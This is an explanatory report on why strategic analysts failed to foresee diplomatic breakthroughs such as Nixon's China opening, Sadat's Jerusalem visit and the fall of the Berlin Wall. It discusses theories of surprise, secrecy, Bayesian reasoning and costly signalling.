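# Why strategic analysts miss sudden de-escalations and positive regime changes

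## What it means to miss a diplomatic breakthrough

Scholars of intelligence call an event a strategic surprise when a government did not expect it and it upsets the assumptions behind that government's policy. They have written mostly about attacks, above all the Japanese raid on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the Egyptian and Syrian offensive against Israel in 1973 and the hijackings of 11 September 2001. Welcome events have also surprised governments. Few people outside a small circle in Washington and Beijing expected Richard Nixon to visit Communist China, and few Israelis expected an Egyptian president to address their parliament. The almost bloodless collapse of Communist rule in East Germany in the autumn of 1989 surprised the intelligence services of both blocs and most newspapers.

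De-escalation is a marked fall in hostility or military risk between rivals, with or without a treaty. Diplomats call it détente when tension eases but the rivals remain rivals. A diplomatic surprise, the strategist Michael Handel's term, is a sudden, unexpected change in a state's foreign policy that alters its relations with others. Positive regime change is the largely peaceful replacement of a repressive government by a freer one. The eight cases below span sixty years.

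| Case | What informed people expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban, 1963 | On 8 May President Kennedy said he was "not hopeful at all" | On 25 July negotiators in Moscow concluded a ban on all tests except underground ones |
| United States and China, 1971 | Most governments, the Soviet one among them, expected the hostility to last | On 15 July Nixon announced that he would go to China |
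| Egypt and Israel, 1977 | Israel's chief of staff warned that a visit by President Sadat might be cover for war preparations | Sadat landed on 19 November; the two states signed a peace treaty in March 1979 |
| Missiles in Europe, 1987 | Many Western specialists thought the American proposal to scrap a whole class of missiles was made to be refused | On 8 December Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty doing so |
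| Berlin Wall, 1989 | Early in the year the East German leader, Erich Honecker, gave it another 50 or even 100 years | Border guards opened it on 9 November |
| German unity, 1989–90 | On the night the Wall opened, Chancellor Kohl said unity would take years | Germany united on 3 October 1990 |
| Egypt, 2011 | President Mubarak told President Obama that the protests would soon be over | Mubarak resigned on 11 February |
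| Saudi Arabia and Iran, 2023 | Five rounds of talks in Baghdad had brought no agreement, and few observers looked to China as a mediator | On 10 March the two agreed in Beijing to restore relations |

Some of the expectations in the middle column are better evidence than others. RealClearWorld's *Everyone Missed Signs of Change in East Europe* (2009) points out that Honecker had one of the world's most extensive internal spy services, but a dictator who says that his border will last a century is stating policy as much as making a forecast. Mubarak's remark was private, and so probably sincere. Arnold's *Non-State-Led Strategic Surprise and U.S. Foreign Policy* reports that he told Obama, "I know my people". Egypt belongs on the list only with a qualification, because the army removed the country's elected president in July 2013.

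### Analysts and the task of warning

In the United States, "analyst" usually means an intelligence officer. The American agencies are unusually large, with their own career tracks and doctrine and a National Intelligence Council that produces agreed medium- and long-term estimates. European services are smaller, and much more of the relevant knowledge comes from diplomats, foreign-ministry desk officers and aid agencies, according to *An analytical framework for postmortems of European foreign policy* (Ikani, Guttmann and Meyer, 2020). Scholars and journalists also make forecasts, usually vaguer ones. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, where volunteers put probabilities on dated questions and the site later scores them, began only in the 2010s, so they existed for only one of the eight cases, the Saudi-Iranian one.

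Strategic warning is the task of telling leaders early about a major change in another state's intentions or capabilities. This definition covers good news as well as bad, but the official ones are narrower. *(Re)defining Warning* (Proctor, 2023) recounts that American doctrine during the Cold War reserved the phrase for notice given before an attack, while "tactical" warning meant notice that the attack had begun. Jack Davis, a veteran CIA analyst, wanted warning to cover "important changes in the level or character of threats to national security interests". His *Improving CIA Analytic Performance* (Davis, 2002) lists Pearl Harbor, the attack on South Korea, the invasion of Czechoslovakia, the Iranian revolution and the invasion of Kuwait as examples of major surprises. The list omits Sadat's journey to Jerusalem, 25 years earlier, and the collapse of the Soviet Union, a decade earlier.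 Proctor offers his own proposals as a more comprehensive vocabulary, but they still describe a warning as a message about "a potentially adverse change in the threat environment".

Gentry and Gordon's concept of warning in *Strategic Warning Intelligence* covers opportunities as well as threats, and the definition Gilmour borrows from them refers to "events of major significance to national interests". But a broader definition may have little effect on a warning office's daily work.

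Analysts are not always at fault when a breakthrough is missed. *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases* (Proctor, 2025), a review in the CIA's journal, describes a recent Norwegian-edited casebook that treats warning as a responsibility shared by intelligence services and leaders. In a Type A failure, the intelligence service does not detect or report the threat. In a Type B failure, the service detects and reports it, but the leaders do not act. Both failures can also occur with breakthroughs, since a minister can ignore a report of a peace offer as easily as a report of tanks.

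### Signal and noise

The usual vocabulary for how analysts miss things comes from Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation. She called evidence that points to an action, or to an adversary's intention to take it, a signal, and the irrelevant or inconsistent evidence around it noise. Her 1962 book *Pearl Harbor* found that American agencies between them had held many of the signals of the Japanese attack in 1941. But other evidence pointed to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia, bureaucracy slowed some reports, secrecy rules kept others from circulating, and nobody at the centre put the evidence together. Thomas Schelling, who wrote the foreword, thought the deeper problem was "a poverty of expectations", in which officials watch for a few familiar dangers and have no way to make sense of anything else.

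Analysts can miss good news in the same way, because a peace feeler is also a signal, and evidence of hostility is then part of the noise. A former Israeli intelligence officer recalls in The Cairo Review (2023) that before the war of October 1973, Israel's leaders ignored or belittled Sadat's peace feelers while they and their intelligence service missed or dismissed the signs of war. An analyst who believed either the feelers or the troop movements had some reason to discount the other. Both were genuine, because Sadat wanted a settlement and was willing to fight to get one.

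### Four kinds of miss

A forecast can be wrong about the direction, timing, or size of events, and some people keep doubting an event after it has happened.

The clearest error of direction in the table is that of Mordechai Gur, Israel's chief of staff. In a newspaper interview published on 15 November 1977, he warned that a visit by Sadat might be a smokescreen for escalating war preparations. In Gur's defence, JTA's *Begin Offers Sadat Choice of Two Dates to Address the Knesset* reports that he gave the interview the weekend before, when a visit still looked remote. By the time it appeared, the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, was hours from issuing the formal invitation, and the defence minister was furious. Most Middle East experts, JTA reported, already thought that Sadat was sincere and driven by economic trouble at home, but they had the advantage of judging an offer he had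 made in public.

Helmut Kohl expected German unification but misjudged how soon it would come. He was meeting Lech Wałęsa, the leader of the Solidarity movement, in Warsaw on 9 November 1989 when the news arrived from Berlin. Wałęsa congratulated him on Germany's coming unification. Kohl replied that it would surely take years, as a member of his party recalls in AICGS's *To Err on German Unity…*, but it took less than one. Much of the West German capital expected an even longer wait. Johnson, a correspondent there in the late 1980s, recalls in *The Berlin Wall ... Seven Minutes that Shook the World* that politicians, diplomats and journalists assumed reunification would not come in their lifetime. Public expectations, however, were rising. German History in Documents and Images' *Survey Results on German Reunification (1951-89)* shows that the share of West Germans who expected a united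 Germany in the foreseeable future rose from 7 per cent in 1983 to 23 per cent in 1989, while the share who ruled it out fell from 60 to 33.

Errors about the size of a change are easy to overlook, because the forecaster can claim to have predicted the change itself. Before the Arab uprisings of 2011, Ikani and colleagues report, most officials across Europe knew that unrest in one North African country could spread to another. The speed and extent of the spread still surprised them, and four long-ruling dictators fell. In the case of the 1963 test ban, the agreed treaty was narrower than the one under discussion. When Kennedy (1963) said in *The President's News Conference* that he was not hopeful, he was referring to a ban that required inspections on Soviet soil and to the deadlock over how many. He was right that this treaty was unlikely, and it was not agreed in his lifetime. In June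 the *New York Herald Tribune*, as quoted in Papers Past's *Test-Ban Talks in Moscow Agreed*, called the outlook dark while describing almost exactly the agreement that followed, with no policing and underground tests still allowed. By 17 July Kennedy was telling reporters that he had hopes of a ban wherever inspections were unnecessary.

The best record of officials disbelieving a breakthrough after it happened is the Israeli army's own minutes. The general staff met on the morning of 22 November 1977, hours after Sadat had flown home. Ynetnews' *Hours after Sadat visit, IDF generals questioned Egypt's intentions* reports that Gur told the meeting the defence ministry and others had instructed him to prepare the war reserve stores for war. Another general complained that Sadat "doesn't say a single word about peace". But IDF Archives' *Sadat visit in Israel* records that Rafael Eitan, a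 future chief of staff, defended the Egyptian president. Officials also disbelieve bad news. When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, years earlier than the Americans had estimated, President Truman's defence secretary at first refused to accept the evidence, and his national security adviser hoped it had been a reactor accident.

### Degrees of surprise, and a definition that needs widening

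Ikani and colleagues propose a finer measure of surprise with three dimensions. They define surprise as the degree to which a person or unit in government recognises that significant events contradict what they had assumed, judged or expected.

| Dimension | Perfect surprise | Significant surprise | Partial surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissonance: the gap between the event and earlier beliefs | Nobody had considered it | Officials had considered it but thought it impossible or very unlikely | Officials had thought it possible but unlikely |
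| Scope: which features surprised | Both the general development and its details | All the main details, though general notice existed | Some important details |
| Spread: who was surprised | The whole government | Most analysts and decision-makers | Only some of them |

The original wording refers to a "threat" throughout, but "event" works just as well. The grading also separates things people tend to confuse. Sadat's wish for a settlement was not new to Israelis who had followed his feelers, but his speech in Jerusalem astonished nearly everyone. Knowledge was also uneven. The head of military intelligence told the generals on 22 November that they knew very little of what Begin and Sadat had said to each other in private. Ikani and colleagues sensibly insist that none of this settles who was to blame. A government can be badly surprised and still cope well, and the most surprised office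 is not necessarily the one at fault.

The standard definition of strategic surprise is harder to adapt. It comes from a 1987 book by the Israeli scholar Ariel Levite, and Barnea (2025) gives it in full in *Strategic Surprise*. An actor suddenly realises that it has been operating on a mistaken threat perception, and the mistake results from a failure to predict, or to prepare for, "a severe and immediate threat to vital national interests". Gur and his doubting colleagues fit the first half, since they perceived more threat than there was. They do not fit the second half, because no severe and immediate threat arrived. A small change to the definition would cover their case, replacing the threat with a major change, for better or worse, that bears on vital national interests. "Failure to prepare" would still make sense. At the same staff meeting, for example, the head of Israel's Northern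 Command complained that Begin had answered Sadat with a traditional speech and offered nothing that could carry the process forward.

Barnea, an Israeli intelligence scholar, uses "strategic surprise" broadly, counting both Sadat's initiative and the Soviet collapse. Azar Gat, whom he is answering, confines the term to the opening of a war. The argument for the narrow usage is that an attacker intends surprise as part of the strategy, while East German demonstrators had no such aim. For this report's purposes, Arnold seems right to reply that what matters to the surprised government is how much the event changes its position, whatever anyone intended.

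### Why both kinds of change can be sudden

Relations between states can change quickly because few people have to decide. Sadat declared on 9 November 1977 that he would go to the Knesset, Israel's parliament. He landed in Israel ten days later, as the Los Angeles Times' *Events Fail to Live Up to Sadat's Initiative* (1987) recounts. Leaders also have reasons to prepare such moves in secret, as Handel explained in his theory of diplomatic surprise.

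Governments overthrown by their own people fall suddenly for almost the opposite reason. The outcome depends on the decisions of very many people, each unsure what the rest will do, and under a repressive regime most hide what they think. Spies therefore have no written plan to steal. Arnold calls such events non-state-led and finds that they have accounted for a growing share of America's strategic surprises since the Iranian revolution of 1979. In the first three decades of the Cold War, the surprises came mostly from other governments. One kind of change can set off the other, as when crowds forced open the Berlin Wall and governments then negotiated German unity in less than a year.

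### Errors and unknowable events

Missing an event does not prove that anyone made a mistake. The political scientist Robert Jervis, as Ikani and colleagues summarise him, separates wrong judgements that came out of a sound process from those that better collection and analysis would have prevented. Israel's dismissal of Sadat's early feelers looks avoidable, since leaders had the evidence and brushed it aside. The failure to foresee the opening of the Berlin Wall on the night of 9 November does not, because that morning nobody, including the East German leadership, had decided to open it. Hertle's *The Fall of the Berlin Wall* describes how news of a muddled announcement about travel rules sent crowds to the crossings, where the guards gave way.

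Attacks can be unknowable in the same sense. Admiral Yamamoto started planning the attack on Pearl Harbor in January 1941, but the Japanese general staff resisted the plan until October. Arnold argues that before then, Americans could not have known of a decision that Japan had not made. The head of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service offered a similar defence after the Arab uprisings, saying that the organisations that held the secrets "had no clue". This is a better excuse for missing the date than for missing the fragility of the regimes because, as Arnold observes, someone has usually foreseen the broad shape of an upheaval without knowing when or how it would come.

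It is hard to tell the two kinds of miss apart afterwards, partly because people misremember what they expected. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked Israeli students to estimate the probability of fifteen possible outcomes, such as a meeting with Mao, on the eve of Nixon's trip to China in February 1972. They did the same for Nixon's visit to Moscow that May, and later asked the students to recall their estimates. About three-quarters tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67 per cent after two weeks and 84 per cent after three to six months. These were students judging the results of trips already announced, so the figures may not carry over to professionals. The Center for the Study of Intelligence, the CIA's in-house research body, cites the experiment and remarks that analysts rarely appear,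 or allow themselves to appear, very surprised. Ikani and colleagues suspect that politicians do the opposite and exaggerate their surprise to excuse having done nothing.

Documents written at the time are therefore better evidence than recollections, and the eight cases differ in how much they rely on each. A transcript records Kennedy's pessimism, and minutes record the Israeli generals' doubts. But Kohl's "years" comes from the memory of a guest on his trip, and the account of the mood in Bonn comes from a journalist writing after the Wall had fallen.

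## Breakthroughs prepared in secret by a few leaders

An army planning an attack has to move troops, fuel and ammunition, which spies, satellites or people living near the border may notice, but a leader planning to make peace with an enemy may have nothing to move. Handel's *The Diplomacy of Surprise* (1981) drew this contrast between military and diplomatic surprise in a comparison of Hitler, Nixon and Sadat. His earlier *The Yom Kippur War and the Inevitability of Surprise* (1977) listed signs that might help Israel tell a real alarm from a false one, including troop concentrations, patterns of communication and traffic, the behaviour of foreign advisers, and mobilisation in several hostile countries at once. Nixon's plans for China needed only one Pakistani airliner in their last stage, so none of these signs would have revealed them.

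Handel attributed both military and diplomatic surprise to noise, deception, rigid ideas about the enemy, poor communication inside organisations, and false alarms that dull people's attention. But the evidence available to analysts differs. Analysts who misjudge an enemy's military intentions can still count its tanks, while those trying to foresee a change of policy have little to study except intentions.

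### Who can keep the secret

Handel thought authoritarian leaders have the advantage in preparing breakthroughs secretly. A ruler who makes every major decision alone need not consult a cabinet, so few people know the secret and few can object. The ruler can also dismiss those who might object, as Stalin did with his foreign minister, Maxim Litvinov, in 1939, a few months before the pact with Hitler. An elected leader normally has to consider public opinion, interest groups, allies and the opposition, and every consultation risks a leak. Handel also suspected that temperament mattered. Hitler and Sadat liked to surprise people at home as well as abroad, and Charles de Gaulle governed a democracy with so little patience for opposition that he could break with long-standing policies. Handel admitted that it was hard to separate the influence of a leader's character from that of the political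 system.

Hart (2018), in *Subversive Diplomatic Surprise*, reached a similar view by studying three hostile surprises: the 1973 attack on Israel, India's 1998 nuclear test and Russia's 2014 annexation of Crimea. She found that the conditions favouring surprise included a strong leader able to restrict information and a small team of trusted advisers. India was a democracy in 1998, so the number of people involved may matter more than the type of government.

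### Nixon's opening to China

Nixon involved very few people in his opening to China. When he took office in January 1969, the United States recognised the Nationalists on Taiwan, not the Communists in Beijing, as the government of China. He wanted better relations with Beijing, partly to contain a future nuclear threat and partly to gain an advantage over the Soviet Union, China's former ally and by then its bitter enemy.

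Nixon encouraged public hints that he wanted better relations with China while keeping the contact itself secret. According to the State Department's summary of its documents, within days of his inauguration he ordered officials to give "every encouragement" to speculation that Washington wanted a rapprochement. The State Department's *Documents on China, 1969–1972* covers an early part of the secret contact, and Burr (2002), in *The Beijing-Washington Back-Channel and Henry Kissinger's Secret Trip to China*, published the White House records of the decisive months.

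| Date | Step | Public or secret |
|---|---|---|
| February 1969 | Nixon encourages speculation about a rapprochement and orders a review of China policy | Hints public, review secret |
| 19 December 1969 | Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, discusses Pakistan's role as go-between with its ambassador, Agha Hilaly | Secret |
| 25 October 1970 | Nixon meets Pakistan's ruler, Yahya Khan | Meeting public, messages secret |
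| December 1970 | A message from China's premier, Zhou Enlai, arrives through Pakistan, and the White House replies | Secret |
| April 1971 | China welcomes an American table-tennis team, and Nixon says that he would like to visit China | Public |
| 27 April 1971 | Hilaly delivers Zhou's next message, which opens the way to a high-level visit | Secret |
| 9–11 July 1971 | Kissinger meets Zhou in Beijing | Secret |
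| 15 July 1971 | Nixon announces that he will go to China | Public |

Kissinger did not know which messenger Beijing would answer, so he tried several. Besides Yahya, he used the Romanian government and Jean Sainteny, an old friend with connections at the Chinese embassy in Paris. The USC U.S.-China Institute's *Getting to Beijing* (2011) also lists Warsaw. The American invasion of Cambodia set the exchange back in 1970, and a White House note that reached Beijing on 5 January 1971 got no answer until late April. Kissinger was about to try Sainteny again when Hilaly arrived with the reply, so even the men running the operation could not have said a day earlier whether it would work.

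To keep his trip to Beijing secret, Kissinger planned to travel openly through Asia, pretend to fall ill in Pakistan, and fly to China while he was supposedly recovering at a hill station. A member of his party recalls in ChinaFile's *The First American Official to Visit China since 1949* that Kissinger developed a real stomach ache too early, in India, and had to conceal it so that he could use the excuse in Pakistan. After a public banquet in Pakistan, the travellers packed and left for the airport at about three in the morning.

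Nixon and Kissinger kept most of their own government out of the preparations for Kissinger's secret trip to China. Secretary of State William Rogers learned of the trip only when Kissinger was already in Asia. The US ambassador in Pakistan, Joseph Farland, had to help with the arrangements, so Kissinger wrote to him directly, at least once through a CIA channel. The CIA and State Department analysts who wrote the formal estimates on China did not have Zhou Enlai's messages.

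American allies had no warning either. Washington and Tokyo had an understanding that they would coordinate any change in China policy, but Nixon did not even try to give Japan advance notice, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute. A month later he devalued the dollar and put a surcharge on imports. The Japanese called these moves the "Nixon Shokku", and they soured relations for years. Taiwan lost more. According to ChinaFile's *Mission to Mao*, the American campaign to keep Beijing out of the United Nations now had little credibility. In October 1971 Beijing took over China's seat on the Security Council, and Washington could not keep a seat for Taiwan even in the General Assembly.

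Secrecy also hid the American concessions on Taiwan. Kissinger and Zhou's first meeting, on 9 July, lasted nearly seven hours, and Burr counts nine pages on Taiwan in the 46-page record. Kissinger disowned any policy of "two Chinas" or of an independent Taiwan. He promised to withdraw two-thirds of the American forces on the island once the Vietnam War was over, and said he expected to settle the question of diplomatic relations early in Nixon's second term. Zhou then called the prospect of diplomatic relations "hopeful" for the first time. In his memoirs Kissinger wrote that Taiwan came up "only briefly". Burr thinks he did not want to provoke Taipei or conservative Republicans. Outsiders in June 1971 who judged the chances of a breakthrough by America's public position on Taiwan were therefore misled.

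The visit itself, in February 1972, met with "almost universal astonishment", according to *Nixon in China* (Policy Options, 2007), a review of Margaret MacMillan's history of the trip.

### Sadat goes to Jerusalem

Beijing knew what Nixon would announce, but Menachem Begin's government did not know what Sadat would say on 9 November 1977, even though Israeli and Egyptian envoys had been talking for some time.

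Earlier contacts had been discouraging. Israel had captured the Sinai Peninsula from Egypt in 1967, and before the war of October 1973 Kissinger gave Prime Minister Golda Meir and her defence minister, Moshe Dayan, Sadat's proposals for its return. Alpher, in *We Downplayed the Signs of Peace, Then Downplayed the Signs of War*, writes that they could not tell whether Sadat was offering full peace or only an end to hostilities. He thinks this hardly mattered, because they were not prepared to give up all of Sinai for either. Dayan said publicly that he preferred Sharm al-Sheikh, at the peninsula's southern tip, to peace. He and Meir told Kissinger they would consider the proposals after the elections due in late 1973. Sadat reportedly did not answer Meir's offers of secret face-to-face talks. Israeli military intelligence had described Egypt's new president as narrow-minded and "a mediocre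 statesman", according to the scholar Ofer Israeli. Officers who believed this had little reason to expect Sadat to act boldly, whether to make peace or to start a war.

After the war, Yitzhak Rabin's government opened a secret channel in Morocco with Hassan Tuhami, Egypt's deputy prime minister. Begin won the May 1977 election, made Dayan his foreign minister and kept the channel open. Alpher, who served in Israeli intelligence at the time, reports that Rabin travelled to Morocco in a blond wig, and Dayan in a fedora and without his eye patch. Other messages went through the Shah of Iran and Nicolae Ceaușescu, the Romanian president. Kissinger had discussed contacts with China with Ceaușescu seven years earlier.

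Neither side fully confided in Washington. President Jimmy Carter wanted a conference in Geneva at which Israel would face all its Arab enemies, with the Soviet Union as co-sponsor, and Egypt and Israel both disliked the idea. When Dayan, the Israeli foreign minister, visited the United States in October 1977, he insisted to American officials that a separate agreement with Egypt was possible. They thought he was fantasising. He was right, though secrecy had kept the details from them.

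On 9 November Sadat told the Egyptian parliament that he would go anywhere, even to Jerusalem to address the Knesset, if this would save the lives of Egypt's sons. EBSCO's *Sadat Becomes the First Arab Leader to Visit Israel* reports that he had discussed the visit in advance only with his foreign minister, Ismail Fahmy, who objected vigorously. Begin's formal invitation arrived through the American ambassador on 15 November, Sadat accepted it, and Fahmy resigned. Sadat landed in Israel on the evening of the 19th. Shlomo Gazit, the head of Israeli military intelligence, later wrote that as far as anyone knew Sadat had decided alone, without advisers or staff work, in which case an Israeli spy on the Egyptian planning staff could not have given advance warning.

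The riskiness of Sadat's visit to Jerusalem probably helped to hide it. "The greater the risk, the less likely it seems", Handel wrote of surprise attacks, and Wirtz (2024), in *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise*, calls this Handel's risk paradox. A weak side plans something so audacious that the strong side dismisses the evidence as harebrained, which makes the plan more likely to succeed. Wirtz argues in *Theory of Surprise* that one theory can explain surprise in diplomacy as well as in war. Sadat's case fits the paradox fairly well. He could not take Sinai back by force, and the visit was certain to enrage other Arab governments and might have gained him nothing. Nixon's case fits badly, because he led the stronger power and risked much less. In both cases, though, speed and secrecy made it harder for people other than the negotiating partner to interfere. Fahmy could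 resign, but neither he nor the other Arab governments had time to stop Sadat's visit.

The Israeli army prepared for the possibility that Sadat's visit was a trick. Its chief of staff, Mordechai Gur, had already warned in a newspaper that the visit might be a cover for war preparations. He also urged the public not to "get carried away", according to i24NEWS's *With historic 1977 visit, Egypt's Sadat turned Israel's reality on its head* (2017). An official from that period told the same outlet that nobody knew whether Egyptian commandos would jump out of the aircraft firing. Snipers lined the rooftops. On Friday 18 November, the day before the landing, military intelligence reported heavy Egyptian forces moving towards the Suez Canal, and one minister proposed a partial mobilisation. Begin listened to everyone and decided to go ahead with the visit as planned. The Jewish Chronicle's *1977*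 adds that the Israelis later learned the Egyptians had moved their forces because they had noticed Israeli manoeuvres in Sinai a few days earlier and suspected an attack.

This episode shows why troop movements, which Handel rightly listed as evidence of a coming attack, can mislead analysts when peace is coming. The report of troop movements was accurate, but mobilising in response might well have ended the visit.

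After the visit, the army was still arguing about whether Sadat was sincere. Gazit, who gave the opening review at the general staff meeting just after Sadat left, had himself been debating whether the trip was a deception. The Jerusalem Post's *Defense Ministry reveals new details on Sadat's historic visit to Israel* describes Gur and the defence minister, Ezer Weizman, as divided over whether it was a "brilliant" trick or a sincere initiative. All the generals present had fought in the war that Sadat started in 1973. The politicians who had talked with him were quicker to believe him. Sadat had promised Weizman "no more war", and documents published by the Israel State Archives show that Begin and his deputy, Yigael Yadin, agreed that Egypt's desire for peace was genuine, as far as they could tell.

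### Cuba in 2014, Saudi Arabia and Iran in 2023

Leaders can still prepare such moves in secret despite satellites, leaks and mobile phones. On 17 December 2014 Barack Obama and Raúl Castro simultaneously announced that the United States and Cuba would restore diplomatic relations, which Washington had broken off in January 1961. Two White House aides, Ben Rhodes and Ricardo Zúniga, had been meeting Cuban officials for eighteen months, mostly in Canada. Pope Francis wrote to both presidents, and the Vatican hosted a late round of talks. Most observers had expected small steps at best while Cuba held Alan Gross, an American aid contractor imprisoned since 2009, and while the trade embargo, which only Congress could repeal, remained law. The negotiators arranged Gross's release in a package that included an exchange of spies, and the two countries restored relations with the embargo still in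 place.

Saudi Arabia and Iran agreed on 10 March 2023 to reopen embassies within two months, after four days of closed talks in Beijing. *Mideast plan shows China's diplomatic strength* (Shi, 2023) identifies the negotiators as Ali Shamkhani, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, and Musaad al-Aiban, the Saudi national security adviser. Like Kissinger, Rhodes and Tuhami before them, neither man ran a foreign ministry. Analysts who focus on a country's foreign minister may be watching someone who does not know about the talks.

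Recent evidence had pointed away from an agreement between Saudi Arabia and Iran. The two states had had no diplomatic relations since January 2016, when a crowd stormed the Saudi embassy in Tehran. In the autumn of 2022 Iranian commanders threatened Riyadh over its media coverage of protests in Iran, and in November American newspapers reported Saudi warnings of an imminent Iranian attack. However, a White House spokesman said on the day of the announcement that the Saudis had kept Washington informed about their talks with Iran. China's role in concluding the talks was more surprising.

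### Were the motives visible beforehand?

Secrecy explains well why outsiders failed to predict when these breakthroughs would happen, but not why so few thought a breakthrough likely, because a government can hide its messages more easily than its reasons for sending them.

In March 1969 the American intelligence agencies agreed a *Special National Intelligence Estimate* on China, a short formal forecast that the State Department has since published. They judged that major changes in China's international posture were unlikely until Mao Zedong died, and that there was "little alternative to continuing hostility toward the US". They also saw that a return to normal diplomacy would win Beijing more recognition at Taipei's expense, which is close to what happened in 1971. Their mistake was to treat Mao as the obstacle. That same year he asked four marshals to report on trends in world politics,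 and two of them, Chen Yi and Ye Jianying, proposed that China play "the card of the United States" against Moscow. Nobody in Washington could have read the marshals' report, which Burr describes using the historian Chen Jian's work with Chinese sources.

The analysts also had unlucky timing. They discussed the draft on 26 and 28 February and approved it on 6 March, just as Chinese and Soviet troops were beginning to fight on the Ussuri River. By August, in a *National Intelligence Estimate* (1969), they thought it reasonable for the first time to ask whether China and the Soviet Union might fight a major war. China now had a strong reason to look for a counterweight, and the American agencies had described the danger themselves. Handel thought that great diplomatic surprises exposed this kind of weakness. Balance-of-power logic should lead observers to expect two states with a common enemy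 to draw together, but leaders and analysts let their settled image of a country override it.

By the spring of 1971 it was clearer that relations were improving, even without Zhou's messages. On 14 April Ray Cline, the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, sent the acting secretary a brief whose title described China's table-tennis diplomacy as a "new page" in relations with the United States. It is fair to say that American analysts missed the possibility of better relations in early 1969 but had the evidence for it by the end of that summer. In April 1971 they could see the improvement, but they could not have known that three months later Nixon would announce a visit to China.

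The motives for the US-Cuban and Saudi-Iranian breakthroughs were publicly reported beforehand. Obama said in Miami in November 2013 that the United States had to update its Cuba policy. He faced no further election, and Latin American governments were insisting that Cuba attend the next Summit of the Americas, in April 2015. Cuba's chief patron, Venezuela, was in economic trouble. A 2019 attack on Saudi oil plants had shown how exposed Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's economic plans were, and in 2021 he said on television that he wanted good relations with Iran. Iran was short of money and allies. China bought large amounts of oil from both countries, and Xi Jinping visited Riyadh in December 2022 and received Iran's president in Beijing in February 2023. An analyst could have listed these facts a month before each breakthrough and would have been right to raise the estimated odds of one.

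The reasons for a reconciliation often exist for years before anyone acts on them. In *Rapprochement Between East and West Germany, the United States and China, Israel and Egypt*, Armstrong asks why these three efforts succeeded where earlier ones had failed, and finds some principles common to the three. Sadat had wanted Sinai back since he took office, and he would have given the same reasons for a settlement in 1972 as in 1977. Kissinger's secret talks with Cuba in the 1970s failed. An analyst who had predicted a breakthrough each time the motives were present would have been wrong much more often than right.

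Sadat's case is the hardest to explain by secrecy. Three days before he landed, the Van Leer Institute in Jerusalem held a closed meeting of intelligence officials and academic experts on Egypt to discuss what he wanted. By then Sadat had made his offer in public, Begin had invited him, and the experts knew the date of the visit. A participant recalled decades later in Ynet that the historians pointed to that year's bread riots in Egypt, and the military men to Sadat's break with the Soviet Union. Both were good explanations, but the participant wrote that nobody in the room believed the visit would lead to a genuine peace agreement.

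## Why conciliatory moves are read as tricks

The experts at the Van Leer Institute had some reason for their doubts, because a government trying to lull an enemy will make many of the same gestures as one that wants a settlement. How much a gesture should change an analyst's view depends on how often each kind of government would make it.

### How much a friendly gesture should count

Bayes' rule is the probability formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival government has truly changed and a 90 per cent chance that it is as hostile as ever and willing to deceive. The rival then releases some prisoners. The analyst judges that a changed government would do this 60 per cent of the time and a deceptive one 30 per cent of the time.

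In a hypothetical group of 1,000 such rivals, 100 have changed and 900 are deceivers. If 60 of the changed rivals and 270 of the deceivers release prisoners, only 60 of the 330 releases are sincere. Seeing a release therefore raises the chance that a rival has changed from 10 per cent to only about 18 per cent.

Now suppose the rival pulls its army out of a disputed province instead, which a changed government would again do 60 per cent of the time but a deceiver only 3 per cent. Sixty changed governments and 27 deceivers withdraw, so the chance of real change is 60 in 87, or 69 per cent. The analyst's starting point matters as well:

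| Chance of real change before the gesture | After a prisoner release | After a withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 17% |
| 10% | 18% | 69% |
| 50% | 67% | 95% |

Two careful people can watch the same withdrawal, agree on how rarely a deceiver would do it, and still end up far apart.

An analyst can reasonably remain doubtful after a prisoner release. But no concession can reduce that doubt if the analyst responds to each one by raising the estimated chance that a deceiver would have made it. If the analyst decides after a withdrawal that only a really cunning enemy would give up a province, and raises that chance from 3 per cent to 60, the withdrawal is no longer evidence either way. In the first example, keeping the prisoners would have lowered the estimated chance that the rival was sincere from 10 per cent to 6, so releasing them must raise it. Treating both refusals and concessions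 as evidence of bad faith is a logical error, whatever the rival intends.

### Costly signals and small steps

A costly signal is a conciliatory act that a state planning to cheat would be unlikely to take because it would lose too much. The political scientist Andrew Kydd (2000) found that trustworthy states can reassure each other with such signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation.

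Suppose, for illustration, that a successful trick is worth 10 to a deceiver and has an even chance of working, so trying it is worth 5 on average. The deceiver will give up something worth 2 to try it, but not something worth 7. A government that wants lasting peace might value it at 20, so an even chance of peace is worth 10, and that government will give up something worth 7. Neither will give up something worth 12. Only concessions worth between 5 and 10 therefore help an observer tell the two apart.

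The main dispute is whether such a range exists in practice. Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments, describe two camps. Offensive realists hold that states must assume the worst about one another, which leads to conflict even between states that mean no harm. Their opponents reply that a well-meaning state should always be able to find a signal costly enough to be believed and safe enough to send.

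Even a costly signal works only if the observer recognizes the cost. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020), in *The Price of Peace*, object that the usual models treat cost as a property of the signal alone, although people tend to accept information that suits their beliefs and dismiss the rest. A hawk and a dove may simply disagree about how likely a deceiver would be to make the same move. Bowen (2021), in *Getting Your Message Across*, argues that American policymakers believed Soviet reassurances when Soviet leaders had risked their own political positions at home, and he tests the idea on nine Cold War cases. Sadat's journey would easily meet that standard, since his foreign minister resigned over it before he had even left.

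In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to build trust without one large gamble. The United States would announce a series of small unilateral concessions, carry out each one on schedule whether or not Moscow responded, and invite the Soviet Union to make similar ones. It would keep its nuclear deterrent throughout and make larger concessions only as Moscow reciprocated. Osgood called this graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT.

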